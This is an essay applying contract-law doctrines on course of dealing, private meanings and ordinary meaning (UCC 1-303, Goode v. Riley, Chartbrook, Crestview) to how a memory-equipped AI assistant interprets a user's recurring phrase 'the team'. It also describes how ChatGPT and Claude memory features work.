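# Course of dealing and private meanings between a user and an AI assistant

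## How past dealings give words a particular meaning

People who deal with each other often come to use ordinary words in senses a stranger would not guess. Contract law has rules for deciding when past dealings determine what a later word means. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude now carry information from one conversation into the next, so the same question arises when a user repeats a word that had a particular meaning in earlier sessions.

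Suppose a user works with three designers. In eleven sessions she writes "send this to the team", the assistant sends the file to those three people, and she does not object. Her employer then promotes her to run a department of nine, including the three designers, and she writes "send the reorganisation plan to the team". Someone who knew only her job would send the plan to all nine, but her past requests suggest she means the three designers. If the assistant sends it only to them and she meant the whole department, it can still send the plan to the other six, who get it late. But if it wrongly sends the plan to all nine, six people will have read a draft about their own jobs, which cannot be undone.

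If the eleven sessions did establish that "team" means the three designers, the word has a private meaning here. A private meaning is one that particular parties give a word but an ordinary reader would not.

### Three terms from commercial law

American commercial law divides histories of this kind into three categories, which section 1-303 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC) defines. The UCC is state law. Duke Law's *Uniform Commercial Code (UCC)* explains that it takes effect only where a legislature enacts it, and that the fifty states have enacted it in whole or in part, with local variations. According to the Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Commercial Code*, the Commission, which drafts statutes for the states to adopt, took on the project in 1940, and the American Law Institute joined in 1942. Pennsylvania enacted the Code first, in 1953, and the remaining states did so within about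 two decades.

The Code covers only certain kinds of commercial transaction. Separate articles deal with sales of goods, leases of personal property, cheques and other negotiable instruments, bank deposits, letters of credit, investment securities and credit secured on personal property. Article 1, which includes section 1-303, contains definitions and default rules for all of these. The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2014) defines "goods" as movable things, so the Code covers a contract for four hundred office chairs but not a contract to employ a designer. If a contract mixes goods with services and the goods are the lesser part, only the provisions that relate primarily to the goods apply, under the amended text in the Maine Legislature's *§2-102. Scope; certain security and other transactions excluded from this Article*.

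Elsewhere the common law governs, meaning the rules that judges have built up case by case, and its ideas are much the same. Open Casebook's *Contract Law* reprints the relevant part of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of those rules that courts often cite. Under the Restatement, a word keeps its generally prevailing meaning unless the parties show a different intention, and courts give "great weight" to conduct under the agreement that the other side has accepted.

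A course of performance is repeated conduct by one party under the present agreement that the other knowingly accepts. The enacted wording in the New York State Senate's *Course of Performance, Course of Dealing, and Usage of Trade* (2014) requires the agreement to involve repeated occasions for a party to perform. It also requires the other party to know the nature of the performance, have an opportunity to object, and either accept the performance or acquiesce by not objecting.

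For an assistant, the counterpart is the earlier turns of one long task. Suppose a user asks for a six-part brief and wants each part sent to "the team" as soon as it is ready. The assistant emails parts one to four to the three designers and shows her the recipients each time. If she has not objected by part five, she has acquiesced to that meaning of "the team". If the assistant had never shown her who received the files, her silence would not count as acquiescence under this definition, because she would not have known what the performance was.

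A course of dealing is conduct in earlier transactions between the same parties that gives them a common basis for reading each other's words. The drafters' comment on an earlier version of the section, in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text*, limits the term to conduct before the agreement and adds that conduct under the agreement may carry equivalent meaning as course of performance. The eleven sessions are the natural counterpart to earlier transactions, provided each was a separate job. But software sets the limits of a session, and these may not match the limits of a piece of business. One report may take four sessions, and one session may include five unrelated errands, so whether conduct counts as course of dealing or course of performance has to depend on the limits of the task.

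The two definitions also differ in what they require of the party who stayed silent. Course of dealing does not expressly require knowledge or a chance to object. The test is whether the conduct is "fairly to be regarded as establishing a common basis of understanding". Any requirement about what the user knew of the eleven sends must therefore rest on the words "fairly" and "common", which are loose enough to be disputed.

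A usage of trade is a practice regular enough in a place or trade that people in it may expect others to follow it. It requires no past dealings between the two parties, but whoever relies on one must prove its existence and scope as facts. The counterpart for an AI assistant is the habits of the user's profession. If people in design studios say "the team" for whoever is on the current project, a model could have learned that from its training data without any record of this user. Her promotion makes this source ambiguous too, because department heads may well use the phrase for everyone who reports to them, and she now belongs to both groups.

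The drafters had a reason for admitting all this. Their comment rejects a "lay-dictionary" reading of commercial agreements, which would take each word in its everyday sense, and equally a "conveyancer's" reading, which would parse the agreement like a property deed. They wanted the parties' language and actions read against commercial practice and the surrounding circumstances. In a companion comment on course of performance, also in the *Comments to Official Text*, they reason that the parties know best what they meant, and that their action under the agreement is the best indication of it. (Section 1-303 goes on to rank the three sources for cases where they conflict.)

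### How an assistant's memory works

Two traders can rely on their own recollections and records of past dealings, but an assistant depends on software for its history, because its language model does not by itself retain one conversation for use in the next. *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (Guo, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in AI agents, distinguishes context, the information currently exposed to a model, from memory, the mechanism that determines what survives from earlier on and when it can re-enter the context. Assistant memory is therefore information that a system keeps from earlier sessions and supplies to the model in later ones. For the eleven sessions to affect the twelfth, the system has to store something from them and put it back into the context at the right moment.

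The way AI assistants write notes about their users has changed a good deal in two years. When OpenAI launched memory for ChatGPT in April 2024, the system made notes only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". A year later, OpenAI added a background process that draws on many past chats and writes notes without being asked. In June 2026, it began rolling out a memory system built on that process, which it announced in *Dreaming*. Anthropic instead changed when Claude's notes are written. The older system summarised past chats every 24 hours, while the current one saves individual topics during the conversation, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

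Suppose either system has by now written the line "User's team: Ana, Ben and Chloe, designers". The line fits two uses of "the team". The user may have meant it as a description of whoever they were working with, which at the time was three people, or as a label for those three in particular, much as a family says "the cousins" and means the two in Leeds. On the day of the promotion, the description would start to cover nine people without changing its meaning, while the label would still cover the original three. The eleven sends don't show which the user meant, since both readings gave the same three recipients every time. The line probably also leaves out the number of sends, their dates and the type of file, any of which might have helped settle the question.

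OpenAI and Anthropic both illustrate their products with phrases of this sort. In OpenAI's example, a user asks what to buy for "my underwater photography setup", and ChatGPT fills in a particular Sony camera, its housing and two models of strobe. The phrase is a description, so if the user buys a different camera, it will refer to that one instead. In Anthropic's example, from *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, a user explains once how her team defines its metrics, and Claude applies those definitions in every quarterly review it prepares. This is closer to a private meaning, because an outsider would take the name of the metric in its usual sense. Both examples are promotional, and neither company presents them as a measure of how often its system interprets such phrases correctly.

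Assistants usually store these notes separately from the conversations they came from. In ChatGPT, deleting a chat does not automatically delete a saved memory that came from it. Claude keeps a separate memory for each project, a workspace that groups related chats. Commercial systems are hard to inspect in more detail, but *Enabling Personalized Long-term Interactions in LLM-based Agents through Persistent Memory* (Westhäußer, Minker and Zepf, 2025) describes a research system in full. The system keeps the most recent exchanges word for word, summaries of a wider stretch of conversation, a long-term store and a user profile. Each item in the long-term store has a timestamp, topic tags, links to five related memories and an embedding of a short summary. An embedding is a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. The profile starts as a form with preset, empty categories,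 which a language model fills in as conversations go on with facts such as the user's name, interests and preferred tone.

Retrieval returns some of this material to the model. In Westhäußer and colleagues' system, one component sorts incoming requests. It sends simple factual questions straight to the component that writes the answer, and requests that need background to a component that searches the stores and selects what looks relevant. A checking step can call for another search. The selected text then helps shape the reply. From what users can see, ChatGPT works similarly. OpenAI tells them in *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* that relevant information from past conversations "may be added to new ones".

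OpenAI states in *Memory in ChatGPT* that ChatGPT looks for earlier context only when that is likely to improve the answer. "Send the reorganisation plan to the team" could therefore reach the model with or without the line about the designers. Without that line, the model will probably use the ordinary meaning of "team", even though nobody decided that it should.

The assistant may retrieve a meaning that the user dictated. If a user had typed "remember that 'the team' means Ana, Ben and Chloe", the stored entry would be closer to the definitions clause of a contract than to a course of dealing, and the assistant would not need to infer the meaning from what the user had sent before. Such entries are rare. Dash (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users and found that the system had created 96 per cent of them unilaterally. *Vulnerabilities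 in Personalization* (2026) reports almost the same proportion for a larger set, tracing only 4.64 per cent of 7,051 memory updates to a direct command from the user. Both samples come from ChatGPT, and the published shares do not separate entries about the meaning of words from entries about diets or holidays. Still, a remembered meaning is much more likely to be one that the system inferred than one that the user dictated.

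A profile that the system inferred is weaker evidence, because it gives a conclusion without the conduct behind it. ChatGPT and Claude both compile such profiles, and Google's Gemini also builds up a picture of the user from past chats, according to Engadget's *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you*. Dash classed 84 per cent of the entries as directly grounded in what the user had supplied, which leaves about one in six with a looser basis. Inferred details are also less stable. ChatGPT keeps a saved memory until the user deletes it, but details drawn from past chats can change as the system reassesses what is useful. Users can generally inspect and correct what the system has compiled, though many may never have looked.

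A search of past conversations recovers the exchanges themselves. Claude runs such searches for paying users who ask about earlier chats, and each search appears in the conversation as a tool call, a visible step in which the model uses an outside program. Here a search might return the requests with their dates, the files, and any remark the user made at the time. A court would want that sort of record before it found a course of dealing. But a search covers either the chats outside projects or the chats within a single project. If the user held her eleven sessions inside a project called "Website" and writes the twelfth request outside it, the search will find none of those eleven.

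### Where the parallel with contracts is imperfect

Section 1-303 does not bind an assistant. "Send this to the team" is an instruction, which is usually not a contract because the assistant doesn't bargain for anything in return. The user is the principal, the person on whose behalf an agent acts, and she can change what she means at any time, whereas a buyer who has settled a meaning with a seller cannot change it alone. The user does have a contract with the company that runs the assistant, but that contract doesn't cover what she means by "team".

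The legal definitions are useful because they describe, with unusual care, something people do anyway when they interpret someone they know. According to a treatise extract on Trans-Lex, an online collection of commercial-law materials, the idea of reading an agreement in light of the parties' previous dealings predates the Code and has force even where the Code does not literally apply.

The assistant also has no opposing interest to protect. When a buyer and a seller disagree over a word, each may have spent money relying on its own reading, and part of the case for holding a party to past usage is fairness to the one who relied on it. An assistant that sent eleven files to three designers loses nothing if "team" means nine people tomorrow. The case for following past usage therefore rests mainly on its value as evidence, because how a person has used a word is a good guide to how she is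 using it now. The six other members of the department do have something at stake, but they took no part in the eleven sessions and so could not have accepted any usage.

The identity of the parties is also less certain than in a contract. Anthropic lets users import memories from other companies' assistants. An imported line about "the team" would record conduct between the user and a different system, and under section 1-303(b), only dealings between the same parties count. A court also interprets a word after the event, using evidence from two opposing sides, while the assistant has to act on the word when the user sends it, or stop and ask.

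There are three possible views of the twelfth request. The first is that words keep their ordinary meaning, so the plan goes to all nine members of the department unless the user specifies otherwise. The second is that a word's established private meaning governs, so the plan goes to the three designers until the user makes clear that its meaning has changed. The third is that the history is only evidence of what the user wants now, so the assistant has to weigh it alongside her promotion and the subject of the file.

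## The view that words keep their ordinary meaning

On the first view, the reorganisation plan goes to all nine people in the department, because that is what a department head ordinarily means by "the team". The eleven earlier sends make no difference, and a user who wants only the three designers can name them. This may seem obtuse in an assistant with a record of those sends. Judges long applied a similar rule to contracts and deeds, and its best-known defender was Oliver Wendell Holmes, who sat on Massachusetts's highest court and later the United States Supreme Court.

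### The deed in Goode v. Riley

The rule's most quoted statement comes from an 1891 dispute over a building lot. George Goode agreed orally to sell Patrick Riley some land on Summer Street in Lowell. The two men had viewed the lot together and seen that a board fence marked its rear line. The deed, however, also included about 1,031 square feet behind the fence, land that Goode did not own. Both men believed that the deed covered only the fenced lot. After they discovered the mistake, Goode asked the court to reform the deed, which means to correct it so that it records what they had agreed.

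In *Goode v. Riley*, Holmes refused to read the deed's description as meaning the fenced lot, although both men had understood it that way and that reading would have made it unnecessary to change the deed. He held that nobody can prove "a mere private convention between the two parties" to give language an uncommon meaning. If courts admitted such evidence, people could claim that by five hundred feet they had meant one hundred inches, or that "Bunker Hill Monument" had meant the Old South Church, another Boston landmark. He thought the risks too great. And if an express agreement could not change what plain words meant, a shared mistake could not do so either.

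Goode still won, because the evidence could show that neither man had agreed to transfer the land behind the fence, even though it could not change the meaning of the description. Cancelling the whole sale would have been unjust, since they had agreed on the rest, so the proper remedy was for Riley to convey the extra strip back. Holmes limited this remedy to real mistakes. Someone who knew the effect of what he was signing could not use an earlier conversation to escape it.

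Correcting the deed, rather than just reading it generously, mattered because of people outside the deal. Holmes pointed out that until the deed was corrected, a later buyer who knew nothing of the mistake could hold Goode to its words. Goode had agreed to give a warranty deed, in which the seller guarantees his title, so he risked a claim over land that had never been his. A private reading would have settled the matter between the two men, but the next buyer would still have relied on a description that both men knew was wrong. Reformation put the correction where that buyer would see it.

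### The normal speaker of English

Eight years later, Holmes (1899), in *The Theory of Legal Interpretation*, gave the general theory behind the rule. A word usually has several meanings, even in the dictionary. The sentence around it and then the rest of the document narrow them. Some uncertainty remains when a court has to match the words to actual things, so the court hears evidence about the circumstances. It then asks what the words would mean "in the mouth of a normal speaker of English" who used them in those circumstances. Like the prudent man by whom the law judges carelessness, this normal speaker is a standard outside the particular person.

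The theory is therefore less literal than it first sounds. The user's promotion is part of the circumstances, and a normal speaker who had just taken charge of nine people would probably mean all nine.

Holmes justified the standard on the ground that a contract expresses the wishes of two people, "and those two adversaries". If they meant different things, the law can either hold both to the normal speaker's sense or let the contract fail because they never agreed. Letting it fail would make contracts much harder to enforce against a party who was losing by them. Holmes argued that holding both to the ordinary sense is also fair, because each has notice that the other will take the words that way and so cannot complain.

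Holmes made an exception for the usage of a place or class. Where such a custom exists, a court may presume that the writer followed it if a normal person in the writer's situation would have. This fits the standard well enough, since outsiders can check a custom by asking other members of the trade. If people in design studios do say "the team" for whoever is on the current project, the first view allows an assistant to take that into account. But the surrounding words can still override a trade's usage. In *Way v. Ryther* (1896), a witness testified that builders and carpenters use "window frames" for a part distinct from the sashes. Holmes replied that the disputed phrase was "window frames set with glass", which had to include the sashes that held the glass.

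The 1899 article treats proper names differently. If a man gives "Blackacre" to "John Smith", and there are two estates and two men with those names, a court may hear direct evidence of which ones he meant. On this theory, each John Smith has his own name, and the two names happen to be spelled alike. If someone who owns several gold watches gives away "my gold watch", the phrase describes any of them, so the court may hear only evidence of the circumstances. "The team" seems more like "my gold watch". A user who had made it a label for Ana, Ben and Chloe might want the rule for names to apply, but that rule covers names that people and places already have, and Holmes would not let two parties transfer a monument's name to a church.

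### How far courts still follow the rule

Later lawyers disagreed about the monument, and *Contract Interpretation 2.0* (Cunningham, 2017) quotes the two leading American treatise writers. Samuel Williston agreed with Holmes that a private convention could not change the name's meaning, though he thought a local or technical usage might. Arthur Corbin held that the parties could make the name mean the church, and asked how any word could prove its own meaning. Cunningham reports that even staunch defenders of the text now accept that words rarely have one plain meaning. Holmes himself wrote in 1918 that a word "is not a crystal". English courts also admit evidence that the parties habitually used a word in a private sense, as the House of Lords confirmed in Chartbrook v Persimmon (2009).

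A milder form of the rule has lasted better. The Restatement's preference for the generally prevailing meaning is only a starting point, and according to the commentary in Open Casebook, courts may still hear evidence against it. This puts the burden of proof on whoever claims the unusual sense. In Frigaliment, a 1960 case about frozen poultry, a Swiss buyer insisted that "chicken" meant young birds fit for broiling and frying. Judge Henry Friendly heard evidence on trade usage, government regulations and market prices, and ruled for the seller because the buyer had not proved the narrower meaning. An assistant following this rule would look at the eleven sends and follow them only if they were convincing evidence of a private meaning.

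Schwartz and Scott (2010) defend the stricter form in *Contract Interpretation Redux*. They concede that a court is more likely to interpret a contract accurately if it sees more evidence. But accuracy costs money, in drafting and in litigation, and they argue that business firms would usually rather have courts decide on a narrow record, chiefly the contract itself. The evidence they would exclude by default includes the parties' practice under prior agreements, the closest thing in a contract case to the eleven sessions. Firms that want a word to have a special meaning can define it in the contract. Requiring them to do so also stops a party from claiming a convenient private meaning after the deal has turned out badly.

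Schwartz and Scott support this with Theodore Eisenberg and Geoffrey Miller's study of 2,865 contracts. The parties chose New York law in 46 per cent of the contracts and California law in under 8 per cent, although California came second only to New York in commercial activity. New York courts keep closely to the text, while California courts admit much more background. But Schwartz and Scott call the available evidence sketchy, and firms may have had other reasons for preferring New York.

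It is unclear how many states take each approach. Schwartz and Scott counted thirty-eight as textualist and nine as contextualist, with the UCC on the contextualist side for sales of goods. Cunningham compared their survey with the Corbin treatise and found that the two classified several states in opposite ways. For Nevada, the treatise relied on a 1991 state supreme court decision, while the survey relied on a 2008 decision by the same court that did not cite the earlier one. States remain divided, according to Schwartz and Sepe (2024), and textualist courts still defend their approach as more predictable.

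The economic argument is much weaker when the reader is an assistant. Looking up eleven old requests takes far less work than a trial, and the user gains nothing by inventing a private meaning to deceive her own assistant. The argument also depends on firms being risk neutral, meaning that they care whether courts are right on average but not how far individual decisions stray. The user with the reorganisation plan does care about the individual decision, because a good average over her other requests will not help her if the ordinary meaning is wrong this time.

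### Reading an instruction as a newcomer would

Under the first view, an assistant would read each request as a competent newcomer to the office would. The newcomer knows the language, the trade and the organisation chart, but has not yet learned how this user talks.

The main attraction is predictability. The details ChatGPT infers about a user can change, so an assistant that relied on them might answer the same request by sending a file to different people in March and in April. Under the newcomer rule, a change in the user's profile could not change who receives a file, and the user could predict the result from her own words without checking what the system had stored about her.

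Anthropic already asks users to write for such a reader. Its *Prompting best practices* recommends thinking of Claude as a "brilliant but new employee" who doesn't know the user's norms and ways of working. It suggests showing the prompt to a colleague who knows little about the task, on the grounds that whatever confuses the colleague will confuse Claude. The advice covers all of Anthropic's current models, including Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It is for people who write prompts and does not bar Claude from using what it remembers. Still, like Holmes, it leaves it to the writer to explain unusual meanings.

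Developers could measure what a newcomer would understand. *Interpreting Contracts via Surveys and Experiments* (Ben-Shahar and Strahilevitz, 2017) proposes that courts ask a large, representative sample of people what disputed wording means and adopt the majority's reading. A developer could do the same with "send the reorganisation plan to the team". The result would depend on what the respondents knew. Most would probably say nine people if they heard only about the promotion, but many might say three if they also heard about the eleven sends. Holmes allows interpreters to consider circumstances but not private conventions. A long habit of speech is arguably both, and his theory gives no clear way to classify it.

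Another argument is that other readers may have to act on the user's words. Suppose the assistant passes the job to a second software agent, which can see the staff directory but not the user's history. That agent will take "the team" to mean nine people, and so might a colleague who covers for the user while she is on leave. Contract law has a comparable rule for standard forms. Under the Restatement provision in Open Casebook, courts interpret such a form the same way for everyone in the same position wherever that is reasonable, whatever each person knew about its terms. According to the commentary, standard forms suit office routines, staff training and even the requirements of machinery. An instruction in a shared workspace to "copy the team on every invoice" serves much the same purpose, because many people and programs will act on it without knowing who wrote it or how she uses words.

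Long software tasks already depend on records that a stranger can follow. Anthropic's 2025 guidance includes sample instructions for Claude to review a progress file, a list of tests and the log of code changes before continuing. A progress note full of private shorthand would be of little use to a session with no memory of the earlier work.

Even so, the assistant can meet the needs of other readers without ignoring what the user means. Goode v. Riley suggests that it is better to correct the document. If the assistant concludes that she means the three designers, it can replace "the team" with their names before passing the request on. The second agent can then follow the words in their ordinary meaning, and the right people receive the plan. The needs of third-party readers are a good reason for the assistant to write plainly to others, but they don't settle how it should read a message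 that only it will see.

### Sessions without memory

Some products let users start a conversation in which the assistant has no record of earlier ones. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* introduced temporary chat as a conversation that does not use memory. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT* (2026) reports that on 27 August 2026 OpenAI began letting users choose whether a temporary chat may draw on what ChatGPT has stored. The version without personalisation remains the default. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, this version does not use memory, plugins or custom instructions (directions that a user writes for every conversation), and the user cannot change the setting once the conversation has started. Users who want the same treatment in every conversation can delete what ChatGPT remembers and turn memory off for the whole account.

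OpenAI's pages differ on whether temporary chats follow custom instructions. *Temporary Chats on the ChatGPT macOS app* promises a "blank slate" but adds that ChatGPT will still follow any custom instructions. If that is right, a user who had defined "the team" in those instructions would keep that definition in a temporary chat on that app, but would lose a meaning inferred from her past requests. Schwartz and Scott would have courts draw much the same distinction between a definitions clause and earlier practice.

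OpenAI presents temporary chat mainly as a matter of privacy. A session without memory applies Holmes's rule only roughly, because he excluded private conventions but allowed the circumstances, and a chat with no memory and no plugins lacks both. The model has no information about the user's promotion or her staff unless she provides it, so she would have to say who is on the team before it could send anything. An assistant that followed Holmes more closely would have the current staff directory but no record of the user's habits of speech.

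### Adversaries and despots

Holmes's argument from fairness depends on there being two adversaries, and an assistant is not the user's adversary. The assistant's situation is much closer to another one Holmes described. If a despot ruled and would cut off your hand or your head for a mistake, he wrote, you would probably use every available means to find out what the despot wanted. The user makes no such threat, but the instruction is hers alone, and the assistant, as her agent, is there to carry out her wishes. It can use the eleven sends to help find out what she wants.

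Yet Holmes did not apply the despot's rule even to statutes, which are the commands of a sovereign. He insisted that courts ask what the statute means, not what the legislature meant. His main reason was constitutional. He supposed that if a legislature later declared that its statute had meant something its words could not mean, the declaration would generally have no effect on dealings in the meantime. He treated wills the same way. A person making a will is a despot over his own property, within limits, but the law requires him to put his commands in writing, so the words must be sufficient when read as a normal speaker would use them.

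Neither reason applies to a message to an assistant. No statute requires the user to put her wishes in a particular form, and if she explains a minute later what she meant, her explanation counts, at least for anything the assistant has not yet sent. The assistant can also ask her what she meant, whereas a court usually cannot ask the author of a will. The comparison with statutes works better for standing instructions that a whole office follows, because people who never spoke to the author will have acted on the words.

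The argument from notice does apply to AI assistants, but its result depends on the product. A user who opens an unpersonalised chat has chosen an assistant that has no information about her, so she has little reason to object if it gives "the team" its usual sense. But if she leaves memory on, she has been told that the assistant draws on past conversations. After eleven requests to send something to "the team" have gone to the same three people, she may reasonably expect the twelfth to go to them too. In that case, the principle Holmes used to defend ordinary meaning supports the private meaning.

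## The view that an established private meaning governs

On the second view, the eleven sessions have settled what "the team" means between this user and her assistant, so the plan goes to the three designers even if a stranger would read the phrase differently.

American and English law both let the parties' own usage override a word's dictionary meaning, but they differ over which usages count and what evidence a court may hear. Under both, it is hard to see how a word could ever conflict with past usage if past usage decides what the word means.

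### Past conduct under the Code

Under section 1-303(d), as published by the New York State Senate, past conduct "may give particular meaning to specific terms" of an agreement, and may supplement or qualify its terms. Reading "the team" as Ana, Ben and Chloe gives a term a particular meaning. If the assistant had also converted every file to PDF before sending it, and the user had come to expect that, the habit would supplement her request with a step she never mentions. If the assistant had always waited until the designers' working hours to send files, that would qualify the word "send".

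The word "may" was added later. Farnsworth (1984), in *Unification of Sales Law*, reprints the earlier version, in which course of dealing and usage of trade "give particular meaning to" the terms. The current wording seems to give courts more freedom to find that past dealings did not change what the terms mean. Article 9(1) of the United Nations convention on international sales is firmer, since it binds the parties to "any practices which they have established between themselves".

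Under subsection (e), a court must read the express terms and the history as consistent with each other whenever that is reasonable. Otherwise, express terms prevail over course of performance, course of performance over course of dealing, and course of dealing over usage of trade. The eleven sessions would therefore outrank any usage of the phrase among design studios. But if the user had spent this week watching the assistant send early drafts of the plan to all nine people, and had not objected, that course of performance would outrank the eleven sessions.

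A judge cannot refuse to consider past dealings just because the contract's words seem clear. Section 2-202, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Interpretation*, covers final written contracts for goods. It bars evidence of earlier agreements that would contradict the writing, but allows course of dealing to explain it. In their comment on that section, published by the Hawaii State Legislature, the drafters reject any requirement that the court first find the language ambiguous. They assume that the parties took their past dealings for granted when they chose their words. Unless "carefully negated", those dealings "have become an element of the meaning of the words used".

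The drafters took the same view in the comment, also from the Hawaii State Legislature, that rejects "lay-dictionary" readings. They wrote that a course of dealing may enter an agreement by "tacit recognition", so nobody has to announce what a word will mean.

In reading the twelfth request, Holmes's normal speaker would start with what department heads usually mean by "the team" and need a reason to depart from it, while the drafters would start by assuming it meant the three designers and look for a sign that the user had ruled that meaning out.

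### Chartbrook and the private dictionary

The leading English statement of this view comes from *Chartbrook Ltd v Persimmon Homes Ltd & Ors* (2009), a House of Lords case about how to calculate a payment. Chartbrook, a landowner, had engaged Persimmon, a housebuilder, to develop a site. On top of a basic price for the land, Persimmon owed 23.4 per cent of the price of each flat "in excess of" a minimum value, less certain costs. Chartbrook subtracted the minimum first and took 23.4 per cent of the rest, giving £4,484,862. Persimmon took 23.4 per cent of the sale price net of costs and then subtracted the minimum, giving £897,051. The judges preferred Persimmon's reading because Chartbrook's, though it followed the ordinary syntax, made no commercial sense.

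That settled the appeal. But Persimmon had also asked the court to read the companies' negotiations, including a letter that offered Chartbrook a share of revenue "if the project performs better than is currently anticipated". Lord Hoffmann, who gave the main opinion, addressed this argument although he did not need to. His account of private dictionaries was therefore not part of the reason Persimmon won, but it was carefully considered, and Lord Hope agreed with all his reasoning.

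English courts do not use negotiations to work out what a contract means. In Prenn v Simmonds (1971), Lord Wilberforce defended this rule by arguing that such evidence is unhelpful, because the parties' positions change with each letter and only the final document records what they agreed. Lord Hoffmann thought this was usually but not always true. In his view, negotiations sometimes contain a real consensus that would help a reasonable reader, and only practical considerations could then justify ignoring them.

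He found several. Lawyers on both sides would have to read all the correspondence and take statements about every conversation, and the result would be harder to predict. Surrounding circumstances are usually matters of objective fact, whereas statements made while bargaining are "drenched in subjectivity". Negotiators might also plant remarks in their letters to help their own side. Similarly, English courts' use of parliamentary debates to interpret statutes had encouraged ministers to make statements in the hope of influencing judges.

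Lord Hoffmann gave less weight to the interests of outsiders. Someone who takes over a contract, or lends money relying on it, has not seen the negotiations and may have taken its terms at face value. But outsiders may be just as unaware of almost any other background fact, and he noted that they must ordinarily either make inquiries or take the risk. He conceded that the rule may sometimes hold parties to a meaning that a fully informed observer would not have given their words, but he kept it because nobody had clearly shown that the alternative would be better.

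The private dictionary principle lies outside this rule. A party may always prove that the two sides "habitually used words in an unconventional sense", whether in negotiations or elsewhere, and ask the court to read their contract the same way. Lord Hoffmann compared this with proving how a trade or a religious sect uses a word. Like a translator's evidence, such evidence shows which language the parties used but not what they agreed. His objections to using negotiations as evidence also have less force here, because a habit of speech does not change with each new offer and would take time to fake.

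### What "after" meant in The Karen Oltmann

The limits of the principle depend on the words "habitually" and "unconventional", and Lord Hoffmann used a shipping case to explain the second. The charterers of the Karen Oltmann had hired the ship for two years, with an option to return it "after 12 months' trading" if they gave three months' notice. The question was whether they could return it only at the end of the first year or at any time during the second. In 1976 Mr Justice Kerr looked at the telexes in which the parties had negotiated the clause. The parties had plainly used "after" to mean "on the expiry of", and he concluded that they had in effect "given their own dictionary meaning" to the word.

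Lord Hoffmann disagreed because both senses of "after" are ordinary English, so the parties had no private dictionary. The telexes showed only which of two conventional meanings they had in mind when they made the deal, and the rule against admitting evidence of negotiations excludes such evidence. If Kerr's approach were right, anyone with an ambiguous clause could bring in the negotiations by calling them a dictionary, and the rule would exclude very little.

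He pointed to two other remedies for parties who had agreed on a meaning. One is rectification, the English name for the reformation that Holmes ordered in Goode v. Riley. The other is estoppel by convention. If two parties negotiate on the shared assumption that a word has a certain meaning, a court may stop either from later insisting on another. A party has to plead these remedies specifically and prove them clearly, so they are harder to use than an argument about what the words mean.

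Lord Hoffmann's principle may not cover the user's request. A group of three and a group of nine are both teams in ordinary English, so "the team" looks more like "after" than like an entry in a private dictionary. If she had always called the designers "the jury", because they pass judgement on her mock-ups, "Send it to the jury" would be plainly unconventional usage and the principle would cover it. The English principle therefore protects private meanings best where a misreading is easiest to catch, since a stranger would find "the jury" odd and ask what she meant, but would see nothing odd in "the team" and send the plan to nine people.

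An English court could still consider the eleven sends when deciding how a reasonable person would understand "the team". They were separate pieces of business, not negotiations over the twelfth request, and Lord Hoffmann accepted that there are no conceptual limits to what can count as background. But they would be one circumstance among others, including her promotion, and would not automatically take priority.

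The closest parallel to a negotiation is a user thinking aloud. She might write "maybe just the designers should see this", then "or perhaps everyone", and finally "send it to the team". Lord Wilberforce's warning applies well here, because her first remark may no longer represent what she wants. The practical objections about cost and planted evidence hardly apply. An assistant should read all three remarks and be slow to treat the first as a definition of "the team".

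### Common law in the United States

American law gives more weight to the parties' own meaning. The first rule in section 201 of the Restatement, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Interpretation*, is that if both parties attached the same meaning to a term, the term has that meaning. The meaning need not be unconventional or habitual. If two share dealers both understood "buy" to mean "sell", a promise to buy a hundred shares would be a promise to sell them, though Holmes would have refused to hear evidence of such an arrangement.

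The other relevant sections of the Restatement fit this approach. Section 212 directs courts to read a final written agreement "in the light of the circumstances". Section 214, also in Open Casebook, lets them consider prior negotiations to establish what the writing means, so a court that followed the Restatement could have read the Karen Oltmann telexes. Section 223 covers course of dealing, and according to Farnsworth its rule is analogous to the Code's.

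If the parties attached different meanings to the same words, section 201 favours a party who neither knew nor had reason to know what the other meant, provided the other knew or had reason to know what the first party meant. Otherwise neither is bound by the other's meaning, and there may be no agreement on the point.

A North Carolina court applied this rule in Joyner v. Adams (1987). A developer, J. R. Adams, had leased land for an office park and would owe extra rent if he had not developed all of it by September 1980. By then one lot had roads, water and sewer lines but no building. The landowner, Marguerite Joyner, had understood the lease to require him to have at least started every building by then. Adams offered evidence that people in the local property market call a lot "developed" once it is ready to build on. The trial judge found that they had meant different things, but awarded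 Joyner $93,695.75 by reading the clause against Adams as its drafter. The appeal court sent the case back because the trial judge had not decided whether either of them knew, or should have known, what the other meant.

Past usage often gives one party reason to know what the other means. After eleven sends, the user has reason to know that her assistant will take "the team" to mean the designers. But if the assistant can see her promotion in the staff directory, it has reason to suspect that she means all nine. Neither could then claim ignorance of the other's meaning, so under section 201 neither would be bound by it. A court can stop at a finding of no agreement, but the assistant still has a file to send, and the closest it can come to such a finding is to ask her whom she means.

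The strongest judicial defence of the parties' meaning is the Supreme Court of California's decision in *Crestview Cemetery Assn. v. Dieden* (1960). Chauncey McKeever, an officer of a cemetery association, had hired a lawyer, Leonard Dieden, to deal with the zoning of its land in Hayward for $7,500, payable only on success. In July 1956 Dieden persuaded the city council to rezone the land by four votes to three. Opponents told both men that evening that they would seek a referendum. McKeever congratulated Dieden anyway, sent him $5,000 three days later and promised the rest. In September the council repealed the rezoning ordinance. McKeever then refused to pay the balance and demanded his money back, arguing that Dieden had agreed to make the land usable as a cemetery.

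Justice Peters admitted that the court might not have read the agreement as Dieden did. But before any dispute arose, both men had behaved as if the job ended when the council passed the ordinance. McKeever objected that conduct can help to interpret a contract only if its words are ambiguous. Peters accepted that as a general rule but asked, "ambiguous to whom?" If the parties' actions show that the words meant something else to them, he reasoned, those actions create the ambiguity. Otherwise a court would enforce a contract that neither party had intended.

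*Crestview* concerns conduct under a single contract, so it is a case about course of performance. The conduct was unusually strong evidence of meaning because McKeever paid $5,000 that he had good reason to keep. The user gave up nothing by staying silent about who received her files, so her silence is weaker evidence that she had accepted a meaning.

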